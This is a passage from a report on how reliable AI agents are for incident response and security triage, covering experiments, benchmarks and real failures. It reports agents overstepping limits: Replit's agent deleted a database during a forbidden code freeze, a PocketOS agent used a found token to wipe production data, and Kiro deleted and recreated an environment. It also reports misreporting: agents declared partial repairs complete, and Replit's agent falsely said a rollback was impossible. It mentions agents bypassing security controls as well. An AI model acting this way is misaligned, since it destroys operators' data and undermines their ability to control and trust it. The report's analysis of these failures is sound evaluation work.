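The "three times" figure comes from the last row, though 46% against 17% is closer to 2.7 times. This large effect applies only to attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Advised analysts did slightly better on the four attacks in each queue that the agent had flagged correctly. Across all five attacks, both groups missed about 0.9 per person, so the advice mainly changed which attacks people missed.

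The analysts had good reason to check "not malicious" verdicts less closely, because Bono had told them that these were correct 95% of the time. The two rows about "malicious" verdicts show no statistically significant difference between the groups, from which Bono concludes that analysts don't accept those verdicts without checking. But around half of each group accepted a harmless email as an attack, so a person who has to approve a block based on such a verdict may not be much of a safeguard, with or without an agent.

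Bono concludes that people should not review "not malicious" verdicts, because reviewers mostly agree with the agent and their time is better spent elsewhere. The data also support a less confident conclusion. If 12% of 1,000 reported emails are attacks, and the agent finds 80% of the attacks and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts, as in Bono's pessimistic case, it wrongly clears 24 attacks. Reviewers who check all 880 cleared emails would catch about 13 of them, raise about 120 false alarms and spend 12 hours at 50 seconds an email. That is roughly an hour per attack caught, not counting the time spent on the false alarms. A bank might well accept that. A quicker option is to have analysts judge a random sample of cleared emails. Hiding the agent's verdict from them would probably help, because the control group was much better at spotting the attacks the agent missed.

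*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports seven tickets at a working security centre on which an AI assistant and the analysts disagreed outright. In all seven, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated an example of malware in the alert's reference section as if it concerned the computer under investigation. The other six could reasonably have been judged malicious or benign. The disagreements are reassuring because they show that these analysts thought for themselves, but counting disagreements misses any ticket that the assistant wrongly drafted as benign and the analyst accepted.

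### When agents review agents

If people are slow and sometimes too trusting, a company might have other agents do the checking. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), using Claude models on software and consulting tasks. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. The researchers compared the compromise chosen by a single agent with the one chosen by a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running the same model.

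The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

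Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than the single agent did, so they found fewer dangerous errors. When they did find one, they more often explained it away or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The evidence was weaker for the recommender.

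The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Naming a lead without the specification helped with most models, but not all. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either.

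None of these agents ran production systems, and other companies' models may behave differently. Still, the pattern is easy to imagine at the shop. A database agent reports that the database is healthy, a release agent reports that the rollback succeeded, and neither places a test order. One agent should confirm that customers can pay and have the authority to reopen the incident if they can't. A person should be answerable for that agent, since it can't be relied on to handle its own mistakes.

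### How much autonomy to allow

In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that it can detect and stop threats at machine speed. An intruder who needs ten minutes to copy a customer database could finish before a person approves a response. Approval also takes up time the agent was supposed to save. In Bono's experiment, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of work, and 83% of that gain came from the emails they no longer had to read.

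If an agent does not handle an alert, a person may not handle it either. Antipov cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which organisations received almost 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unhandled. Vectra AI sells detection tools and the figures are respondents' own estimates, but they would not seem absurd to an analyst at a busy security centre.

Antipov nevertheless wants the agent to investigate freely within fixed permissions, but with much stricter limits on blocking systems, removing people's access and closing investigations. One reason is that the customer's own records can be unreliable. Clocks may disagree, logs may stop arriving, and nobody may have recorded which server handles payments or that an administrator planned to install new software last night. An agent can reach a convincing but wrong conclusion from such records and then cut the company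 off from its own backups. Practitioners have seen some of these problems. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS, in which 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident output that proved wrong.

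Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides consider particular actions. Asking first is worthwhile roughly when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *m* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer notices, *H* the harm a wrong action would do, *m* the minutes spent waiting and *L* the loss per minute while the problem continues.

Suppose the agent is wrong one time in ten, the reviewer catches half of its errors, and an answer takes ten minutes while the shop loses $50 a minute, so waiting costs $500. If a mistaken restart would cost $2,000, asking prevents an average loss of only $100, and the agent should go ahead. If the agent is about to block the account that receives the shop's payments, and a mistake would cost $40,000, asking prevents an average loss of $2,000 and is clearly right. But if the request sits unanswered for four hours,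 the wait costs $12,000, far more than the loss it would prevent. A strict approval rule therefore makes sense only with a paging policy that reaches a reviewer quickly.

Closing cases fits the formula less well. Waiting does little harm in any one case, and anyone can in principle reopen a closed one, but in practice nobody does because a wrongly closed case produces no further warning. A wrongly blocked payment account, by contrast, brings angry phone calls within minutes. This supports Antipov's strictness about closing investigations, even though closing seems milder than blocking. Bono's proposal is narrower, since it covers single reported emails, most of them harmless. A security team could reasonably let the agent close those, check a blind sample every week, and require a person's name on the closure of any investigation that involves a stolen account or an intruder inside the network.

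## Testing how often the agents are right

How much freedom an agent should have depends on how often it is wrong, and that depends on what counts as a right answer. An agent can name the correct program but misunderstand what went wrong in it, or diagnose the fault correctly and then choose a bad repair. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether the tester scored the program named, the diagnosis or the repair.

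### What a tester can score

The table shows how an agent could do well on one measure and still fail the team. It uses the shop's faulty checkout release and suspicious login again, and in this example the login is an intruder's.

| What the tester scores | A right answer at the shop | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The checkout service | The agent thinks the service needs a larger connection pool |
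| Cause | The 1:40 release keeps its connections | The agent proposes a restart, which hides the fault for 23 minutes |
| Repair | A rollback, after which open connections stop climbing | The engineer spends longer checking the agent's work than the agent saved |
| Time saved | Customers can pay sooner than they could have without the agent | The rollback removes a security patch |
| Security verdict | The login is malicious | The agent only repeated what the alert suggested |

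*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these gaps by testing 11 language models on 500 failures. On average, the models named at least one service that was at fault in 76.0% of cases. They connected that service to the symptoms through a verified chain of effects in only 61.5%, and they found the exact set of root causes in 20.7%. A maker could truthfully advertise either 76.0% or 20.7% as "root-cause accuracy".

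A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a good repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Qi and colleagues in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid recovery action. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test on deliberately broken systems, agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the system 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the model. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, and others kept trying until the system recovered. These repairs help customers, but a team that files the agent's first explanation will record the wrong cause.

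Even a mostly accurate agent may save no time. Suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to diagnose a typical incident alone. The agent answers in five minutes and the engineer takes ten to check the answer, but one answer in four is wrong and convincing enough to delay the engineer by another hour. The average is 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 minutes, the same as without the agent.

In security work, an agent can reach the right verdict without investigating. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 test cases based on 129 real incident patterns, calls one version of this "alert parroting", in which the agent restates the alert and adds no new evidence. An agent that calls the shop's login malicious because the alert is labelled "suspicious login" is right in this case, but it would wrongly call a travelling employee's login malicious if it triggered the same alert. *SIR-Bench* therefore gives credit for findings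 beyond the alert, such as which files the intruder opened.

### How testers break a system on purpose

In one of SREGym's 90 problems, software sets up a small social network on Kubernetes, sends it artificial user traffic and gives one of its services the wrong network port. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces and run Kubernetes commands. It has to submit a written diagnosis and then repair the system.

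A second language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether it names the right component, fault and extent of the damage. This model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Ordinary software grades the repair by checking whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

SREGym can also add harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers on its own. These made every agent worse at diagnosis. Claude Code's success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. Clark and colleagues found that the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure, and sometimes dismissed evidence of the real fault because it was unrelated to that anomaly.

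The way a test checks repairs can make it far too easy. ITBench, an earlier benchmark, counts a repair as successful once the alert has cleared. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems.

Incident-Arena has much stricter checks, and the agent has to pass all of them. Its 20 tasks use applications that resemble real production systems, including an open-source platform for online shops, and the agent has up to an hour. After the agent stops, software measures errors and delays for three minutes while traffic continues. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed nothing outside the task's permitted scope.

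### Scores on operations tests

Early results were poor. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the site reliability scenarios. The best model solved about 11% of the 335 failures from real systems in OpenRCA, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). A third benchmark from that period, AIOpsLab, split each failure into separate tasks for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing it.

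Newer agents solve far more of those problems. Clark and colleagues moved 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench into SREGym, and by May 2026 the best agent, a specialised one called Stratus, repaired 83.3% of them without added disturbances. The checks differ from the original ones, so the rise is not purely a gain in ability. Stratus got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 63.7% of runs on the old problems, but in only 17.9% on 13 problems with new kinds of failure. In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors, but Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

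Several newer tests use recorded data, which cannot show whether a repair works. *ITBench-AA* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and IBM, contains 59 incidents, each a snapshot of alerts, logs and other records. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports the best published results on the original OpenRCA. In the live tests, agents work on running systems. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps adding faults while the agent works.

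| Test | The agent's job | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Name the root causes in a recorded incident | 56.2% |
| OpenRCA | Find the component, reason or start time of a recorded failure | 34% to 47%, depending on the system |
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair a live system | Both correct in 60.7% of runs, without disturbances |
| Incident-Arena | Make a lasting repair without doing harm | 64.3% |
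| SRE-Marathon | Handle about 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 41.3 points out of 100 |

These percentages are not comparable. In ITBench-AA, an agent that misses any root cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct. If the shop's release were the only root cause and the agent listed both the release and the database, it would score 50%. A result of 56.2% therefore doesn't mean the agent was right in 56.2% of incidents.

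Scores also go out of date quickly. The best result on ITBench-AA was 47% at its launch in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 56.2% by late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. At launch, longer investigations were not more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that investigated for longer tended to list symptoms as causes.

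### When agents stop too early

Incident-Arena tested ten configurations over a total of 3,000 attempts, and the best configuration used GPT-6 Astra. Agents seldom had much trouble finding something useful to do, and the median agent took its first correct action after 3.3 minutes. In 55% of attempts with a usable record, the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59% of those attempts passed.

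In about half of the failed runs where the agent had made a complete repair, it stopped before the system had recovered, for instance while a queue was still draining or duplicate records remained. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check. Some agents fixed the connection pool and then raised its size past the permitted limit.

Agents also often declared partial repairs complete. On the tasks with several faults, they carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 attempts, and in 549 of those they said the repair was complete. So a team can't treat "resolved" in an agent's report as evidence that the incident is over.

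Paying for more reasoning helped little. Eight of the models ran at five effort levels, and their pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest to 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance. The average cost rose to 2.3 times as much. A team with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on a good automatic check of customers' orders than on the highest reasoning setting.

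### A test of continuous operation

SRE-Marathon is the test most similar to the heartbeat designs that resemble a persistent loop. Software wakes the agent every two minutes for about 90 minutes and gives it the full alert history and its own notes. On average, about six faults are active at once. Each lasts four to twelve minutes before the test software removes it, so an agent that takes longer to repair it gets no credit.

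None of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The top-ranked method used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per wake-up. A runbook program with no language model came second, with a score of 33.5.

An agent earns a third of the credit for a fault by connecting it to the right alerts, another third by then locating it, and the last third by repairing it. One method scored 25.6 without locating any faults. Four methods running on the model Kimi K2.5 increased failed or slow traffic by a quarter to a half compared with doing nothing, though all four reduced it when running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

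Tian and colleagues chose cheaper models to keep each run under $8, and they deliberately overloaded the agents. In shorter runs with only five faults, a simple agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full run. A shop is very unlikely to have 60 faults in an hour, so the result provides little evidence about how agents would handle one outage on an ordinary night. But it does suggest that running a model every two minutes can't replace good alert rules.

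### The value of local knowledge

Gopal and Krishnan, of the company QpiAI, tested whether an agent fails because it reasons badly or because it doesn't know the system. They gave it the same extracted evidence each time and changed only the instructions. In one version, they added rules about which measurements point to which fault. Software with access to the correct answers had derived these rules from the agent's mistakes on one installation. On a second installation of the same system, the rules raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 28 of 78.

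Rules that people wrote with an AI assistant solved 19. Removing a five-step reasoning procedure from the prompt did not make the agent worse and may have helped. Gopal and Krishnan also report that RCAFlow, which scored 34% to 47% in the table, scores between 10% and 16% without its knowledge base.

The second installation had the same layout and types of fault as the first, so the rules might not help with a different system. This makes a general benchmark score a weak guide for an operator. The shop's results will depend heavily on whether someone has written down that checkout normally uses 40 connections and that a steady rise in that number usually means a faulty release.

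### Security tests

Security benchmarks measure different parts of the work. CyberSOCEval covers malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether an agent should close an alert. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests investigation more directly by having agents search 57 tables of security logs from a controlled Azure environment to answer questions about attacks. Language models wrote the 7,542 questions, and most of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

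In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that the leading prompting techniques scored 56.3% on *ExCyTIn-Bench*. In the version of the paper for the 2026 ICML conference, the best average reward is 0.606, where 1 is perfect. But each question specifies what the agent should look for, while an analyst with a new alert has to work out which questions to ask.

Two tests of alert triage reached very different results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised false alarms almost perfectly in sets of 100 and 35 alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent on 1,247 alerts. Each missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from an attack.

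One likely reason is that the agents in the smaller test received the relevant network traffic with each alert, while those in the larger test had to search for evidence. Tsegai and colleagues also used a different model, GPT-4.1, so the need to search may explain only part of the difference.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign of safety, although it may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a computer's name. One type of agent dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

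Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, in which one agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can order more searches. With the same model, AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts.

The improvement is large, but this set of alerts was easy in one respect, because two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have beaten AIDA, missing 2.2% of attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody could have known to use that filter beforehand, and in a real company ordinary visitors cause web-server errors all the time. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well AIDA can tell an attack from a harmless event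 that triggers the same rule. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it, so it needs a trial on new ones.

### The makers' own figures

AWS says customers and partners in the DevOps Agent preview reported resolution times up to 75% shorter, investigations 80% faster and 94% root-cause accuracy. It doesn't say how many incidents these figures cover, how customers chose those incidents, who judged the answers or whether partly correct answers counted. Because the 75% figure is a maximum, the typical saving could be much smaller.

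The 94% figure could be accurate if the incidents were routine and a correct cause was defined generously. It is far above any score in the operations tests, but those tests use harder faults and stricter grading, so they don't disprove it. The evidence for the time savings in AWS's customer stories is weaker, because it consists of comparisons between single investigations and estimates of how long staff would have needed.

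Microsoft reports more than 1,300 agents across its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. In an earlier version of its announcement, it claimed the agents saved over 20,000 engineering hours every month, but in a later version it gave 20,000 hours as the total. That total is about 34 minutes per mitigated incident, whereas 20,000 hours a month for six months would be almost three and a half hours per incident.

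Neither version explains how Microsoft estimated the hours, what counts as "mitigated", or how many incidents the agents attempted. Without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate a success rate. If the agents attempted 200,000 incidents, for example, mitigating 35,000 would mean that most attempts failed. Microsoft also says that Ecolab, an early customer, cut its daily performance alerts from 30–40 to under ten. A team can get fewer alerts by raising the limits that trigger them, so that figure alone doesn't show that Ecolab's service improved.

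Buyers can get firmer evidence by asking for results on public tests. Clark and colleagues say that Datadog and the maker of Devin Oncall, another operations agent, have used SREGym in product releases. Buyers still need to know which version the agent's maker ran, how many attempts it made, and whether it added disturbances.

### Who ran the tests, and how people compare

Few of these tests are fully independent of companies that sell agents or models. Clark and colleagues received support from the Laude Institute, the US National Science Foundation and research programmes connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they tested. Several of these researchers also helped build Stratus. The lead researcher on Incident-Arena works at Abundant AI, and one of the four people behind AIDA works at Google, which sells a triage agent.

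Most of the results show the agents performing poorly, so a bias in the sellers' favour is less likely. But the people who build a benchmark have an incentive to make it hard, because a test that every agent passes attracts little attention. They may choose problems that are harder than those in an ordinary week's work.

Comparisons with people are rarer. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but a score as low as 18% doesn't always mean the test is impossible.

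Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own phishing agent, and this is the strongest evidence on how such an agent affects analysts' work. The trial can't show how often the agent is right, because the experimenter planted the agent's errors. Orange's figure of a 40% shorter response time comes from its own records, with no control group.

### A worked example with 3,000 alerts a day

Even accurate agents can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a security team receives 3,000 alerts a day, three of which are real attacks, and its agent catches 95% of attacks and correctly dismisses 99% of harmless alerts. The alert volume is close to the average in Vectra AI's survey, and the other numbers are assumptions.

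| Average per day | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 2.85 | 29.97 | 32.82 |
| Agent dismisses | 0.15 | 2,967.03 | 2,967.18 |
| Total | 3 | 2,997 | 3,000 |

The analysts get about 33 alerts a day instead of 3,000. About 30 of them are harmless, so only 9% of the agent's warnings are real. The agent also misses about one attack a week.

The agent's overall accuracy is 99.0%, but a program that dismissed every alert without reading it would be 99.9% accurate and miss all 21 attacks a week. A buyer should therefore ask separately for the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless alerts dismissed.

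AIDA's escalations would also be correct much less often if attacks were rarer. In its test, 18% of the alerts came from attacks, and about 95% of its escalations were correct. Its published rates imply about 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same rates, if it received 3,000 alerts a day and only three came from attacks, it would raise about 35 false alarms a day, and only 8% of its escalations would be correct.

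Missed attacks are also hard to find by sampling. In this example, only about one dismissed alert in 19,800 is a real attack, so an analyst who rechecked 100 random dismissals a day would need about 200 days, on average, to find one. Random checks work much better for reported phishing emails, because attacks are more common among them. For rare attacks, the team should stage harmless imitation attacks, such as a test account that logs in from abroad and forwards its mail, and count how many the agent catches.

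### Running a trial on past incidents

An operator can learn more from its own incidents than from any of these scores. AWS suggests having its agent investigate an incident from the past 30 days again and comparing the results. This is a sensible start, but one incident proves little, and the agent may find the answer in the closed ticket. A better trial takes a few weeks of part-time work:

1. **Choose the incidents before running the agent.** The shop could take its last 30 in a row, so that nobody picks the ones that suit the agent. It should add some rare faults and a few alerts where nothing was wrong, and report those separately.

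2. **Write down the answers.** Two engineers who know the incident agree on the component, the cause, the repairs that would have worked and the ones that would have done harm. If nobody ever found the cause, the right answer is that the evidence is inconclusive.

3. **Hide the outcome.** The agent should get only the records that existed when the alert fired, plus those from the next ten minutes or so. The team removes closing notes, chat messages, later code changes and any runbook page that someone wrote afterwards, and starts the agent with an empty memory. It also has to cut off access to the live system. The faulty release is gone by now, so an agent that looks at today's checkout will find it healthy.

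4. **Run each incident three times.** A model can give different answers to the same question. An agent that is right once in three attempts is much less useful at night than its best answer suggests.

5. **Include a cheap alternative.** This could be the existing runbook or the same model with one simple prompt. The runbook program came second in SRE-Marathon, and the simplest of the five standard agents did best in the test by Tsegai and colleagues.

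6. **Grade without knowing the source.** Someone puts the answers from the agent, the alternative and the original engineers into the same format and removes the names. Another engineer scores the component, the cause, the evidence and the proposed repair separately. "I don't know" should count as a failure to diagnose, but not as a wrong diagnosis, because it doesn't send anyone in the wrong direction.

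Tests need to score an agent's evidence separately from its final answer, because a lucky guess won't help with the next incident. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) identifies 16 common reasoning failures across 48,000 simulated failure runs with six models. Some of these reasoning failures predict whether the final answer is correct.

Thirty incidents give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If the agent finds the right cause in 20 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. That is reason to doubt that it would reach 94% at the shop, but the range is too wide to choose between two agents that scored 20 and 22. Running each incident three times doesn't give the precision of 90 separate incidents, because runs of the same incident are not independent.

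For security alerts, the shop needs two samples. It can use every confirmed attack from the past year to estimate what share of attacks the agent catches, and all the alerts from a few randomly chosen days to estimate what share of harmless alerts it escalates. It then weights the two rates by how often attacks and harmless alerts actually occur, as in the worked example. If the agent calls an old alert malicious and the team had closed it as harmless, an analyst should recheck it, because the team may have been wrong.

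Old records can't show whether a repair works, so the team has to plant faults in a test environment, let the agent repair them, and check the result under traffic and after a restart. Some of the faults should have two causes, because the agents in Incident-Arena often fixed only part of the problem.

A team can't use past incidents to measure time saved either, because engineers have already solved them. In the fairest test, the agent investigates every new incident for the next few months, but software shows its findings to the on-call engineer in only half of the incidents, chosen at random. The team then compares how long customers were affected in each half. If an engineer asks to see hidden findings during a serious outage, the team should show them but still count the incident in its original half, since moving it would put the hardest cases in the half where engineers see the agent's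 findings.

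## Failures in use and what was changed after them

Agents have also failed in actual use. The four best-documented failures all began with a person's request rather than an alert, and three involved coding tools. At Amazon and the software company PocketOS, the agents had more access than their tasks needed. At Replit, an agent did something its user had forbidden, and at Meta, an engineer followed an agent's wrong advice. Most evidence about hostile input, which is text that an attacker plants for an agent to read, comes from laboratories.

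### Too much access at Amazon and PocketOS

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, failed in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times learned about the disruption from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, work on a problem without intervening. According to a blog post in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, Kiro's solution was to delete and recreate a production environment.

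The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also made the change without the second person's approval normally required.

Amazon blames the disruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Its statement leaves out who noticed the problem. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

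Both accounts can be true, since the role allowed the deletion and the agent chose to carry it out. An engineer with the same role could have made the same choice, but might have hesitated before deleting a live environment to repair it. Amazon's remedy makes sense under either account, but its wording suggests that a colleague reviews who gets access to production, which is less strict than reviewing each command an agent runs there.

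Amazon's statements about a second incident are harder to reconcile. The company first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", as The Decoder also reports, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be accurate if something failed internally, but outsiders can't check because AWS never published its internal report.

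PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

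The agent had run into credentials that didn't match, misdiagnosed the problem, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task, and the deletion caused a data loss. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting production data, and didn't ask for confirmation.

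At first, Railway seemed unable to recover anything. Within days it restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Railway also added guardrails and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases. A delay is a good safeguard because nobody has to recognise a mistaken request in advance. But it helps only if somebody notices the loss within two days, so a table read once a month could be permanently deleted before anyone looks for it.

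### A forbidden deletion at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything, Tom's Hardware reported. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, had declared the freeze and was about 12 days into building an application with the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded after seeing Lemkin's public post about the deletion.

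The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute point out that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Their subject is which records an agent may show a user, but the argument applies equally to a freeze. If the database had rejected all changes, the deletion would have failed regardless of what the model did.

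The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025). An engineer who believed this during an outage might spend hours rebuilding data that a restore would return in minutes. Teams should therefore try the restore before accepting that it is impossible.

When Lemkin asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model writes such explanations afterwards, in response to the question, so they are poor evidence of what led to the deletion. The same applies to the written confession in the title of Crane's article. A log of the agent's tool calls is much better evidence for deciding what to change.

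Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. He also promised a refund and a post-mortem, according to NDTV. Separating the databases matters most, because an agent working on the development copy then cannot reach customer data.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked for help on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse the question. The agent went beyond the analysis and posted an answer (Sumsub, 2026, *Rogue AI Agent at Meta Triggers Security Incident After Exposing Sensitive Data*). An engineer followed the advice and exposed a large amount of sensitive company and user data to Meta staff who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the leak to the Guardian (Down, 2026, *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes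 large sensitive data leak to employees*).

*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and set off an internal alert at Meta's second-highest severity level. The agent didn't need permission to change who could see the data, because the engineer already had that permission. Meta does not appear to have published what it changed afterwards.

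Of the four cases, this one most resembles the work of AWS DevOps Agent, which also gives people advice to act on. A read-only role would not have prevented the leak. At the online shop, an agent might recommend opening a storage bucket to every employee so that the checkout team can read one file. If a tired engineer follows that advice, the shop has the same problem as Meta. Requiring a second person to approve changes to access rights would help, whether a person or an agent suggested them.

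### What these cases show about background agents

The four cases don show how often alert-triggered agents fail. They don't even give a failure rate for coding agents, because nobody counted the coding sessions that went well. Background agents also tend to start with less access than coding agents. The guardrail on AWS DevOps Agent would have refused a deletion made under the agent's own role, and Azure SRE Agent blocks delete commands.

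The PocketOS failure shows how an agent could get around both limits. The agent used a token it had found, so the permissions of its own identity did not restrict it. Operations agents read logs and settings, which often contain such tokens. An operations agent that also has a general tool for sending web requests could use a found token on a service outside the guardrail. The model is no protection either, because the PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model Microsoft uses in its price estimates for Azure SRE Agent.

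Having a person nearby protected these companies less than one might expect. Nobody can read and cancel a command within nine seconds. People helped more afterwards, because Crane and Lemkin found out quickly and could start the recovery. A background agent that makes the same mistake at two in the morning may go on making others for several hours before anyone notices.

The AWS team that runs the servers behind Kiro now uses Kiro's command-line version to triage its own alarms, as the agent's developer describes in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). This time the agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts, so even if it misdiagnosed a fault as badly as in December, it could not delete an environment to fix it.

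### Few public failures of alert-started agents

Very few detailed public accounts describe an alert-triggered agent acting on a wrong diagnosis, locking out legitimate users or closing a real attack as harmless. The published material is mostly remarks by people who run or study such agents.

In Somarouthu's system, a program watches the ticket queues and starts one session for each ticket. When an alarm fired at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later. About 97% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Engineers' corrections go into every future session, but Somarouthu admits that the process for capturing these lessons failed once by accepting whatever text was pending. A bad lesson can spread much further than a bad entry in AWS DevOps Agent's file for a single alarm, because it reaches every investigation.

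Somarouthu also mentions hundreds of corrections across thousands of completed runs. This is a rare indication of how often engineers disagree with an operations agent, but the rate could be one correction in 50 runs or one in three. Some corrections may also concern a report's wording rather than a misidentified cause.

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says Claude is extremely good at searching logs and traces but still struggles to distinguish causation from correlation when it looks for a root cause (Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*). An example would be blaming the shop's latest release for a payment company's outage.

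Reliability engineers also worry about what an agent does after such a mistake. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that agents should answer every alert first and page a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he also expects that agents will one day face an incident too complex for them and make it worse by attempting repairs. People who join late will then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more changes.

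He reasons that a controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, and that this complexity also makes its behaviour hard to predict. As evidence that agents do things no colleague would, he points to the July 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls. Those agents weren't doing operations work, so the comparison is loose. The SRE-Marathon runs in which agents increased failed or slow traffic are closer to his scenario.

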